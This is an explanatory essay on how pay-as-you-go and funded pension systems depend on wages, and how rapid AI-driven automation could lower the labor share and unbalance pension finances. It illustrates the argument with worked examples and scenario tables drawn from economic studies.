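# Pension Systems and Asset Prices under Rapid Labor-Replacing Automation

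## How pay-as-you-go and funded pensions pay retirees

Countries finance pensions in two main ways. Under pay-as-you-go, the government collects contributions or taxes each year and pays them to that year's retirees. Under funding, people save while they work, and their savings buy assets such as shares and bonds that later pay for their retirement. Most rich countries use a mixture of the two.

Both pay-as-you-go and funded pensions depend on wages. Pay-as-you-go contributions are usually a percentage of pay, and most people who save for old age save out of pay. Few people have worried about this dependence over the long run, because economists expect the wage bill (total labor income, or average pay times the number of workers) to grow about as fast as the economy. But in one scenario, which is not a forecast, artificial intelligence would do much of the work that employers now pay people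 for, and output could keep growing while the wage bill stagnated or fell.

### One year's money

Suppose a country has 300 workers and 100 retirees. Each worker earns $40,000, so the wage bill is $12 million. The government charges a pay-as-you-go contribution of 20 percent, collects $2.4 million and sends each retiree $24,000. The replacement rate, meaning the average pension divided by the average wage, is 60 percent. The government pays out all the money within the year and invests none of it. Each worker has contributed $8,000, which the government records, and expects younger people to pay for their pension in turn.

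The economist Nicholas Barr (2002), in *Reforming pensions*, writes the balance in one line:

sWL = PN

Here s is the contribution rate, W the average wage, L the number of workers, P the average pension and N the number of pensioners. Contributions stand on the left and benefits on the right. (In practice the law often charges contributions on only part of the wage bill, for instance by exempting pay above a ceiling. That part is the contribution base, or "taxable payroll" in the United States.)

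Contributions to a pay-as-you-go system rarely equal the pensions it pays. Governments cover shortfalls from general taxes or by borrowing, and many keep a reserve. According to *Assets earmarked for retirement*, a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), more than two-thirds of the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries hold one. Korea's was worth 47.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2024. The American reserve, the Social Security trust fund, held $2.5 trillion in Treasury debt that cannot be traded, so one part of the government owes the money to another.

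Now suppose the same country funds its pensions. The 300 workers still give up $8,000 each, but the $2.4 million goes into pension funds. The 100 retirees own assets worth $30 million, which they bought over their own working lives. Those assets pay 4 percent in dividends and interest, or $1.2 million. The retirees want to spend $2.4 million, so they also sell $1.2 million of assets. The workers' funds spend half of the $2.4 million on those assets and the other half on newly issued shares and bonds, which pay for new machines and buildings.

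Each retiree again receives $24,000. Half comes from company profits and interest payments. The other half comes from selling assets to buyers, who in this example are workers saving out of their wages.

Real pension funds depend less visibly on selling assets, because the same institution usually collects contributions and pays pensions. It can pay pensions out of new contributions and sell assets only if it runs short. In 2024 pension providers generally took in more in contributions than they paid out in benefits, according to the OECD's *Pension Markets in Focus 2025* (2025). In effect, though, the fund is still exchanging retirees' assets for workers' contributions. Where saving is compulsory, the law ties contributions to wages, as it does in pay-as-you-go systems. Australian employers, for example, had to put 11.5 percent of wages into their workers' pension accounts from July 2024,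 up from 11 percent, according to the trade publication IPE.

### What the plan promises

Pension plans also differ in what they promise. A defined benefit plan promises a pension set by a formula, typically a fraction of a worker's pay for each year of service. A defined contribution plan sets the contributions, and the pension depends on how much the saver's account turns out to be worth. Either type can be pay-as-you-go or funded.

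| | Defined benefit | Defined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay-as-you-go** | US Social Security | Notional accounts, which credit contributions with a legally set interest rate and hold no assets |
| **Funded** | Traditional employer plans in the Netherlands and Switzerland | Individual retirement accounts; most newer British workplace plans |

Funded defined benefit plans held 97.5 percent of Dutch pension plan assets and 88.8 percent of Swiss ones at the end of 2023, though Dutch funds have been preparing to move to a new system under their country's Future Pensions Act. Across the 44 countries and territories for which the OECD has figures, the share of pension plan assets held by employers' defined benefit plans fell from 39.7 percent in 2014 to 31.9 percent in 2024.

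In a defined contribution plan, the saver bears the risk, so a bad decade for shares or a poor rate on the annuity (the income for life that an insurer sells in exchange for the savings) means a smaller pension. In a funded defined benefit plan, the employer has to make up the shortfall. According to Barr, that cost can then fall on current workers through lower pay, on shareholders and taxpayers through lower profits, and on customers through higher prices. A state pension spreads the cost even more widely, since the government can cut pensions, raise contributions or taxes, or borrow.

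A defined benefit pension depends on the worker's wages, so the promised benefit grows with wages until retirement. If automation makes wages stagnate, new promises will stagnate too, whatever the fund earns.

### Two claims on the same output

Barr (2021), in *Pension design and the failed economics of squirrels*, argues that the choice of financing method matters much less than people think. Retirees want food, heating and medical care, which they can either store up while working or get from people who are working during their retirement. Storage is costly, nobody knows at 40 what they will want at 80, and a nurse's time can't be stored. Barr allows a few exceptions, such as owning a home, but most of what retirees consume has to come from people who are working at the time.

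Workers provide for retirement by acquiring a claim on things that other people will produce later. This claim is a promise in a pay-as-you-go pension and a set of assets in a funded one. Either way, Barr writes, "Money is irrelevant unless the production is there for pensioners to buy."

Suppose a large generation in the country above retires and a smaller one replaces it, so the number of workers falls from 300 to 150. Each worker still produces and earns as much as workers did before. The pay-as-you-go system now collects $1.2 million. Either pensions fall by half, to $12,000, or the contribution rate doubles to 40 percent, or workers and retirees split the loss.

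Barr argues that a funded system has the same problem even if every retiree has saved enough, because the smaller workforce produces too few goods for those savings to buy. If retirees hold bank deposits or government bonds, they try to spend more than the smaller workforce wants to save, so prices rise and their money buys less. If they hold shares, they try to sell more than the smaller workforce wants to buy, so share prices fall. In both cases they end up with less than they expected, for the same reason as pay-as-you-go retirees.

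Productivity growth solves the problem for both systems. Suppose the 150 workers each produce twice as much and earn $80,000. The wage bill is back at $12 million, a 20 percent contribution raises $2.4 million, and each retiree gets the promised $24,000. The replacement rate has fallen to 30 percent, but the pension still buys as much as promised. Funded retirees are fine too. Workers who earn twice as much want to save twice as much for their own old age, so 150 of them buy as many assets as 300 did before.

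Barr considers whether a country that is not growing can support its retirees by buying claims on other countries' output. British workers, for example, can buy shares in Australian factories and later live on Australian goods. This helps if Australians are not also retiring in large numbers and the Australian dollar keeps its value when many British pensioners sell it.

The argument convincingly shows that no pension arrangement lets retirees consume what nobody has produced. It is less conclusive about how output is divided, because a promise to tax wages and a share certificate are claims on different parts of national income. This difference hardly matters in Barr's example, where having fewer workers reduces both output and the wage bill, and growth then raises both.

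### What each system pays back

Even when enough goods are available for retirees, the two systems differ in how much a worker gets back for each dollar paid in. Economists have understood this difference since Paul Samuelson's work in 1958 and Henry Aaron's in 1966. *Pay-As-You-Go Social Security and the Aging of America* (Viard 2002), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, explains it using only arithmetic.

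In a simple example, each generation works for one period of about 30 years and spends the next in retirement. From one period to the next, pay per worker doubles and the workforce grows by half. In period 1, the 100 workers of generation 1 earn $100 each, a wage bill of $10,000. In period 2, the 150 workers of generation 2 earn $200 each, a wage bill of $30,000. The government introduces a 10 percent pay-as-you-go contribution on wages in period 1. Generation 1 pays $1,000, which goes to people already retired. In period 2, generation 2 pays $3,000, which goes to generation 1, so generation 1 receives three times what it paid.

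In symbols, generation 1 pays sW₁L₁ and receives sW₂L₂, so the payback per dollar is

sW₂L₂ / sW₁L₁ = (W₂/W₁) × (L₂/L₁) = (1 + g)(1 + n)

where g is the growth of pay per worker and n the growth of the workforce. The contribution rate cancels. As long as it stays the same from one generation to the next, a pay-as-you-go pension returns the growth of the wage bill and nothing else.

A funded pension earns the return on capital. Viard assumes that a dollar of investment becomes five dollars a generation later, so generation 1 could have turned its $1,000 into $5,000. Over 30 years, that is a return of 5.36 percent a year, compared with 3.66 percent for pay-as-you-go. Under Aaron's rule, the starting point of *Resolving Aaron’s Social Insurance Paradox* (2025), pay-as-you-go can make everyone better off if wage growth plus population growth exceeds the interest rate.

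In the United States, funded pensions are usually thought to pay more than pay-as-you-go. Viard puts real growth in labor income at 3.37 percent a year from 1929 to 2001 and cites estimates of 5 to 7 percent for the historical pre-tax return on capital. But savers do not keep the whole pre-tax return, and they bear risk to earn it. Pay-as-you-go looks much better when compared with the interest on a safe government bond.

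The lower return on pay-as-you-go reflects a transfer to the first retirees, not waste. People who were already old in period 1 received $1,000 without having paid anything. Generation 1 loses $400 compared with investing, because it contributes $1,000 and the $3,000 it receives a period later is worth only $600 in period 1 when a dollar grows fivefold. Generation 2 loses $1,200 a period later, worth $240 in period 1, generation 3 loses the equivalent of $144, and so on forever. In period 1 value, these losses add up to exactly the $1,000 that the first retirees received. A country that switches to funding still has to cover that cost somehow.

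Returns also fell across generations in the United States. Viard cites estimates that put the real yearly return on Social Security at 37 percent for people born in 1876 (who paid in for only a few years), 12 percent for those born in 1900, 5 percent for those born in 1925, and about 2 percent for everyone born from 1950 on.

Whether the choice is secondary, as Barr holds, or worth several percentage points a year depends largely on whether funding adds to the stock of machines and buildings. If it does, output is higher later and the higher return is a gain for the country as a whole. Barr doubts that funding reliably adds to this stock. People made to save in a pension fund may save less elsewhere, a government that borrows to keep paying existing pensioners absorbs part of the new saving, and any rise in saving ends once the fund has matured.

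### How large the two systems are

Public pension spending roughly measures the size of a country's pay-as-you-go pensions, and the assets in pension plans measure the size of its funded pensions. The spending figures below come from the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions* and are for 2021 to 2023, depending on the country. The asset figures come from the asset survey for the end of 2024.

| | Public pension spending (% of GDP, per year) | Pension plan assets (% of GDP) | Public pension reserves (% of GDP) |
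|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16.1 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Japan | 9.2 | 29.2 | 42.7 |
| Denmark | 7.5 | 206.4 | none |
| United States | 7.3 | 153.3 | 8.7 |
| Australia | 3.4 | 135.1 | 8.6 |
| OECD | 8.1 | 95.2 | 11.4 |

The spending column is a yearly flow and the asset columns are stocks, so they are not directly comparable. For a sense of scale, drawing 5 percent a year from American pension assets would yield about 7.7 percent of GDP, slightly more than the government spends on public pensions. (Most of those assets belong to people who have not yet retired, so this is a yardstick and not an estimate of what retirees receive.)

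The OECD figure for assets is misleading for the typical country because it divides total assets by total GDP, and the United States holds 71 percent of the assets. In 17 member countries, pension plans hold assets worth less than 20 percent of GDP. Total assets across the OECD reached $70.3 trillion at the end of 2025, up 11.7 percent in a year, according to preliminary OECD data reported by IPE.

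An Italian retiree lives mostly on money the state collects from current workers, while an Australian retiree depends far more on assets. Americans and Danes rely heavily on both. According to Barr, growth is the remedy for a shortage of workers in all of these systems because "higher output generally implies higher wages". Higher wages increase the contributions that fund the Italian's pension and enable workers to buy the Australian's shares. Automation could raise output without raising wages, in which case the goods would exist but the wages that were supposed to pay for retirees' claims on them would not have grown.

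## What a sharp fall in labor income would mean

A fall in labor income could mean a fall in employment, the average wage, the wage bill (the total that workers earn), or the labor share (the wage bill divided by national income).

These measures can move in opposite directions. Take the country from the previous section, with 300 workers who earn $40,000 each, and suppose its national income is $20 million. The wage bill is $12 million, so the labor share is 60 percent. Now suppose automation cuts the labor share to 40 percent. The effect on workers depends on what happens to output and jobs:

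| | Workers | Average wage | Wage bill | National income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 300 | $40,000 | $12.0 million | $20 million | 60% |
| Output grows by a fifth, everyone keeps a job | 300 | $32,000 | $9.6 million | $24 million | 40% |
| Output grows by half, a third of the jobs disappear | 200 | $60,000 | $12.0 million | $30 million | 40% |
| Output doubles, everyone keeps a job | 300 | $53,333 | $16.0 million | $40 million | 40% |

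Pay-as-you-go contributions follow the wage bill, so they raise as much money when a third of the jobs disappear as they did before automation.

By definition, the wage bill equals the labor share times output, so

growth of the wage bill ≈ growth of output + growth of the labor share

The last term is the proportional change in the share. A fall from 60 to 40 percent is a fall of one third, and output has to rise by half to keep the wage bill constant (0.40 × 1.5 = 0.60). That requires output growth of about 4.1 percent a year if the fall takes ten years, or 8.4 percent a year if it takes five. The growth of the average wage is the growth of the wage bill minus the growth of employment.

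Some evidence already suggests that AI is affecting hiring without affecting pay. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed American companies. They estimated each company's exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) from how its share price moved when use of such agents grew. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, mostly for junior positions. The wages they advertised did not fall. This is early evidence about hiring, since not every advertisement leads to a hire and share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and it is of little use for estimating changes in the wage bill.

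### How automation divides income

Economists who study automation usually model production as a set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. "Machine" here includes software and the computers that run it, and what firms pay for machines counts as capital income.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use this task model to work out what AI might do to the American economy by 2030. (The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.) In their middle scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the work that people did in 2024. In three quarters of those cases, or 9 percent of all the work, it replaces the worker, and in the rest it helps the worker go faster. Either way, the cost of the task falls by about 36 percent.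 The labor share starts at 60 percent and changes in four ways:

- **Displacement.** When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. Losing 9 percent of the work cuts the labor share by 9 percent, to 54.6 percent.
- **New tasks.** Technology also creates work that did not exist before. Korinek and colleagues assume one new human task for every four that machines take over, which brings the share back up to about 56 percent.
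- **Weak links.** Cheap contract review is of limited use without someone to negotiate the contract. As automated tasks get cheaper, a larger part of spending goes to the tasks that people still do, and the share rises to about 57.2 percent.
- **Scarce capital.** Firms compete for a limited supply of computers and data centers, so the rental rate of capital (what a unit of capital earns in a year of use) goes up. More spending goes back to machines, and the share falls to about 56.3 percent.

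These are approximations, and the full model gives 56.1 percent.

Workers can still be better off with a smaller share of income. The cheaper tasks raise the economy's productivity by about 3 percent (0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, where 0.45 is the logarithmic fall in cost). If investors could add any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the whole gain would go to workers and the average wage would be about 5.5 percent higher than without AI. With capital in limited supply, the average wage is about 2 percent higher.

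Automation harms workers most when a machine is barely cheaper than the person it replaces, because the worker loses the whole wage while output hardly rises. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". Korinek and colleagues model a version of their middle scenario in which AI mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks, and capital is in very limited supply. GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of the wage bill.

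### When more capital helps workers

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If the elasticity between capital and labor is 2, firms use about 2 percent more capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. Capital and labor are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, and having more of one makes the other more valuable.

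Suppose capital per worker quadruples and nothing else changes. Writing σ for the elasticity, K for capital and L for labor, the ratio of capital income to labor income is proportional to (K/L) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Starting from a labor share of 60 percent, this gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share after capital per worker quadruples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 43% |
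| Unlimited (machines and people are interchangeable) | 27% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is 0.5, quadrupling the number of machines cuts the earnings of each machine to a sixteenth of their former level relative to wages, so machine owners receive a smaller share of income. If the elasticity is above 1, earnings per machine fall slowly enough that the owners' share rises as they accumulate more machines.

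Korinek and colleagues assume that AI and workers are interchangeable within a task, but that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. They note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. At 0.5, extra capital by itself raises the labor share, so the share falls in their scenarios because firms move tasks from people to machines fast enough to outweigh this effect.

### The labor share so far

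The American labor share has already fallen a long way. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. In the early 1950s it was 65 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website. (In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published 52.8 percent for the second quarter, but a revision of the national accounts then changed the recent figures.)

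Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline in the US labor share of national income to 2001. He said in a November speech that the decline had sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep in the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

Even so, total pay has kept growing. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked rose by 0.2 percent and hourly pay by 1.0 percent after inflation, so total pay rose by about 1.2 percent in real terms. The labor share fell because nonfarm output grew faster, by 2.3 percent.

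How much of the long decline in labor's share of income is real depends partly on what statisticians count. The Commerce Department measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. That share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes the work of the self-employed and leaves out government, nonprofit organizations and owner-occupied housing.

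Self-employment makes labor's share of income hard to measure because a plumber who owns her business earns one income from both her work and her van. The Bureau estimates the split by assuming that the self-employed earn as much per hour of work as employees do. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, attributed about a third of the published decline up to that time to this assumption.

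Housing affects capital's share of national income because the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves counts as capital income. Matthew Rognlie, in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), found that housing explained the whole postwar increase in capital's share after depreciation. Housing can't explain much of the fall in the Bureau's series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

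A similar dispute concerns intangible assets such as software and research. Statisticians once treated a company's spending on writing its own software as a running cost. They now treat it as investment, which adds the same amount to output and to capital income without changing anyone's pay. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), found that this accounting change explained the entire decline in the American labor share.

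All these studies predate the recent drop. Barr thinks accounting explains part of the decline and that a downward trend remains after adjusting for it. A pension system that charges contributions on payrolls collects the same amount whether or not statisticians count software as investment.

Barr named three explanations from the research for the decline: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. It would also be a mistake, then, to attribute all of it to automation.

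### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues start every scenario from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, then vary how much work AI can do, how widely firms adopt it, how much it saves, and how often it replaces a worker outright. They compare each scenario with an economy without AI that grows 2 percent a year. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62 percent of employment) and everyone else, whose work AI does not affect directly.

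| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
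| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Wage bill, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

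Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In the substantial scenario, about four percentage points of national income shift from labor to capital in four years, nearly as much as shifted in the United States in the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by about a third, so the wage bill is almost exactly what it would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Capital owners receive all the extra output. There is also a large shift in wages between workers. The wage bill of cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower than without AI, and that of other occupations is higher by nearly as many dollars.

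The cancellation is a coincidence of the numbers chosen and depends heavily on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors provide 3 percent more capital for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate. If they provide only 1 percent more, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3 percent higher than without AI, the labor share is 41.2 percent, and the wage bill, by the identity above, is about 17 percent lower. If investors provide unlimited capital at an unchanged return, GDP is 43.3 percent higher, the labor share is 49.1 percent, and the wage bill is about 17 percent higher. Whether the wage bill rises or falls therefore depends on how fast companies could build data centers and power plants in such a boom, which nobody knows.

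Whether workers lose their jobs or take lower pay depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, pay in cognitive occupations is 42 percent lower than without AI, but overall unemployment is only 3.1 percent, so a government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss the lower pay. If wages adjust very slowly, pay in those occupations is 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but unemployment is 15.2 percent.

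Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expect AI to do and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with a labor share of 57.2 percent. The model leaves out robots that could take over physical work, as well as recessions in which unemployed people spend less and others lose their jobs as a result. Both could make the outcome worse for workers. The model also stops at 2030, before most people now paying into a pension will retire.

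### Could the labor share fall close to zero?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labor were complements. An extra hammer is worth little without a hand to swing it, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages, and workers kept about two thirds of income. They think this could change if AI and robots could do everything that people do, including making and running other machines. Adding capital would then no longer require more workers. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor would be above 1, and capital's share of income would approach 100 percent as owners accumulated more machines.

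Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, production needs both physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking. If AI remains a tool that only people can use, it becomes so plentiful that its share of income shrinks to nothing, and human work keeps a stable share alongside physical capital. If AI can do every essential task without people, the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce input, and their share of income rises toward 100 percent.

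*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) sets out the main counterargument. If people must still do some essential tasks, then automating everything else leaves human work as the limit on output, and wages rise. Farming is an example. Machines took over most of the work, food became cheap, and spending moved to things that machines did less well.

The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines do, and keep the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. In a simple version of the model,

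capital income / labor income = (β / (1 − β))² ÷ (K/L)

Automation raises the first term and shifts income toward capital, but income shifts back toward labor as capital accumulates and K/L rises. If the share of tasks done by machines rises from half to three quarters, the squared term rises from 1 to 9, so capital per worker has to rise ninefold for labor to keep its share, with better machines counted as more capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that the two forces can balance forever. If firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, machines end up doing nearly all tasks while the labor share settles at a constant level above zero.

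The disagreement is therefore about whether some essential work will always need people. Trammell and Patel describe a world in which none does. The model of Aghion, Jones and Jones also behaves very differently in that case, and growth can accelerate without limit. If some human work remains essential, it protects workers better in the long run than during a rapid transition. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and people still do all the physical work, yet the labor share falls to 45 percent. Unlimited capital would raise it only to 49 percent.

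Wages would not have to fall even if the labor share dropped close to zero. If the share fell from 60 to 6 percent, output would have to grow tenfold to keep the wage bill the same. At 15 percent growth a year, that would take between 16 and 17 years. If the share fell that far before output had grown tenfold, workers would be poorer in the meantime.

Many people don't expect a sharp fall in labor income. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after industrial machinery and computers spread. Labor's share of American income mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, and ITIF calculates that it would have to drop about five percentage points in one year before tax revenue fell.

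The historical evidence for this view has weakened. According to estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but replaced only about half of the lost tasks between 1987 and 2017. Moving to a different kind of work is also hard. In the 2010s, only 19 percent of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work did so outside those occupations.

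The wage bill may not recover even when displaced workers find new jobs. They typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. A laid-off manager who takes a job at 20 percent less pay no longer counts as unemployed, but her pension contributions are 20 percent lower.

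## Why a shrinking wage bill unbalances pay-as-you-go pensions

Lower pay reduces contributions, so a pay-as-you-go system runs short unless pensions fall in the same proportion, in which case retirees bear the loss.

### The balance condition

Barr's equation, sWL = PN, sets contributions equal to pensions. Dividing both sides by the wage bill, WL, gives

s = (P/W) × (N/L)

P/W is the replacement rate and N/L is the number of retirees per contributor. Their product is the balancing rate, the contribution rate at which the system collects exactly what it pays out. In the country with 300 workers and 100 retirees, the balancing rate is 60 percent × 1/3 = 20 percent.

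The average wage affects the contribution rate needed to balance the system only by changing the replacement rate, the ratio of the average pension to the average wage. Suppose the law sets every pension, old and new, at 60 percent of what the average worker earns that year. If pay halves from $40,000 to $20,000, contributions halve and so do pensions, from $24,000 to $12,000. The contribution rate needed to balance the system is still 20 percent, and there is no deficit.

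The labor share cancels in the same way. Hernández de Cos, Jimeno and Ramos (2017), in *The Spanish Public Pension System*, a Bank of Spain paper, measure both sides against GDP:

pensions / GDP = (N/L) × (P/W) × labor share

contributions / GDP = s × labor share

By their figures, Spain in 2015 had 31 pensions for every 100 people of working age, and 55.8 of those 100 people had jobs, so there were 0.56 pensions per worker. The average pension was 43.9 percent of the average wage, so the contribution rate needed to balance the system was 24.4 percent. Workers and employers paid 21.2 percent, and the system ran a deficit.

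Falling labor income can therefore cause a deficit if the number of contributors falls, or if pensions don't follow current wages.

### Lower pay and fewer jobs

If the example country's GDP is 100 and its labor share is 60 percent, the wage bill is 60. A 20 percent contribution raises 12, and pensions cost 12. If automation then raises GDP to 125 and cuts the labor share to 40 percent, the wage bill falls to 50 and contributions fall to 10.

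The wage bill could have fallen from 60 to 50 because everyone kept their job and average pay fell by a sixth, to $33,333. Or pay could have stayed at $40,000 while one job in six disappeared. The effect on the pension system depends on the benefit rule:

| | Contributions | Cost of pensions that follow current wages | Cost of pensions set by past wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 workers earning $33,333 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
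| 250 workers earning $40,000 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

If pension spending stays at 12 while the wage bill falls to 50, the balancing contribution rate is 12/50 = 24 percent. When pay falls and pensions don't, the balancing rate rises because the replacement rate rises to 72 percent (a $24,000 pension against a $33,333 wage). When jobs disappear, it rises because there are 0.4 retirees per contributor instead of 0.33. Tying pensions to current wages protects the budget against lower pay but not against lost jobs.

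Layoffs can also add retirees. If ten of the 50 people who lost their jobs are old enough to claim a pension and do so, there are 110 retirees for 250 workers, and the balancing rate is 26.4 percent. (Early retirees usually get smaller pensions, which would offset part of this.)

In an aging country, the employment rate greatly affects the contribution rate that pensions need. Hernández de Cos and colleagues calculated that keeping Spain's replacement rate unchanged would require a contribution rate in 2050 of 47.1 percent if 60 percent of working-age people had jobs and 40.4 percent if 70 percent did.

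In Spain, too, pensions kept growing while the economy that paid for them did not. Nominal GDP was about the same in 2015 as in 2008, but spending on contributory pensions rose from 7.6 to 10.7 percent of GDP. Aging, lower employment and a higher replacement rate contributed about equally to this rise. The replacement rate rose partly because new retirees, whose pensions reflected more recent careers, had larger pensions than the retirees who died. Spain's social security system went from a surplus of 2.2 percent of GDP in 2007 to a deficit of 1.5 percent in 2015.

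The falling share of wages in GDP played only a small part in this, reducing contributions by 0.4 percent of GDP. Because output stagnated during this recession, it is a better guide to what happens when jobs disappear than to what happens when automation makes a country richer.

### Easier to afford out of output, harder out of wages

In the example, GDP grows by a quarter while pensions stay at 12, so pensions fall from 12 percent of GDP to 9.6 percent. By this measure the country can afford them more easily than before, even though the pension system runs a deficit of 2, or 1.6 percent of GDP.

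Before automation, workers earned 60 and kept 48 after pension contributions. If the government raises the contribution rate to 24 percent to close the pension funding gap, they keep 38 of the 50 they now earn. Their take-home pay has then fallen by 21 percent, while capital income, which is exempt from pension contributions, has risen from 40 to 75.

Raising the rate may also shrink the wage bill further, because it makes workers more expensive to employ. If the increase reduced the wage bill by 2 percent, to 49, the balancing rate would be 24.5 percent. Heer, Polito and Wickens (2026), in *Pension systems (un)sustainability and fiscal constraints*, estimate that most advanced economies have little scope to fund more pension spending by taxing labor over the next 30 years.

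A system that already gets some of its money from general taxes is less exposed. Contributions supply about 85 percent of the Spanish system's resources, and the central government provides most of the rest. Hernández de Cos and colleagues include such money in their balance condition. If general taxes worth a share β of GDP also pay for pensions, the highest replacement rate that the system can afford is

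P/W = (s + β / labor share) × (L/N)

When general taxes fund part of pensions, a lower labor share raises the affordable replacement rate, because the tax money is larger relative to wages. Suppose the example country had charged a 15 percent contribution, which raises 9, and added 3 percent of GDP from general taxes. After automation, contributions raise 7.5 and general taxes 3.75, so the deficit is 0.75 instead of 2. This assumes that general taxes still yield 3 percent of GDP, which is optimistic if they come mostly from income tax on wages.

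### How indexation reverses its effect

Most rich countries raise pensions each year with prices, so that a pension keeps its purchasing power. While real wages are growing, this is cheaper than raising pensions with wages. Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 125 and the labor share stays at 60 percent. The wage bill rises from 60 to 75 and contributions at 20 percent raise 15, but price-indexed pensions still cost 12, so the contribution rate needed to cover them falls to 16 percent. If the labor share instead falls to 40 percent, the wage bill shrinks to 50 and the required rate rises to 24 percent.

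Hernández de Cos and colleagues give a formula for the long-run effect under Spanish rules. A full pension equals a worker's average pay over the last 25 years before retirement, adjusted for inflation, and then rises with prices for 20 years of retirement. If real wages grow by 1 percent a year, the pension averages 80 percent of what people still at work earn. If wages grow by 2 percent, it averages 65 percent. Putting falling wages into the same formula shows the opposite effect:

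| Real wage growth per year | Average pension, relative to current wages | Balancing rate, if 20% is enough when wages are flat |
|---|---|---|
| +2% | 65% | 13% |
| +1% | 80% | 16% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% |
| −1% | 126% | 25% |
| −2% | 160% | 32% |

A system reaches these levels after wages have changed at the same rate for about 45 years. Wages that fell 1 percent a year for that long would end up 36 percent lower, so the lower rows describe a very long slump.

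Governments can also let inflation cut real pensions. When real wages grow by 1 percent a year, each percentage point of inflation not matched by pension increases lowers the average replacement rate by about 6.5 points.

Under wage indexation, by contrast, retirees lose when wages fall. US Social Security combines wage and price indexation, since wage growth raises a worker's first pension and prices determine later increases.

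Higher productivity, the usual remedy for pension deficits, works because wages tend to rise with it, as de la Fuente argues in *Productividad y pensiones* (2019). In the example, output per worker rises by a quarter but pay falls by a sixth, so the productivity gain does not help the pension budget.

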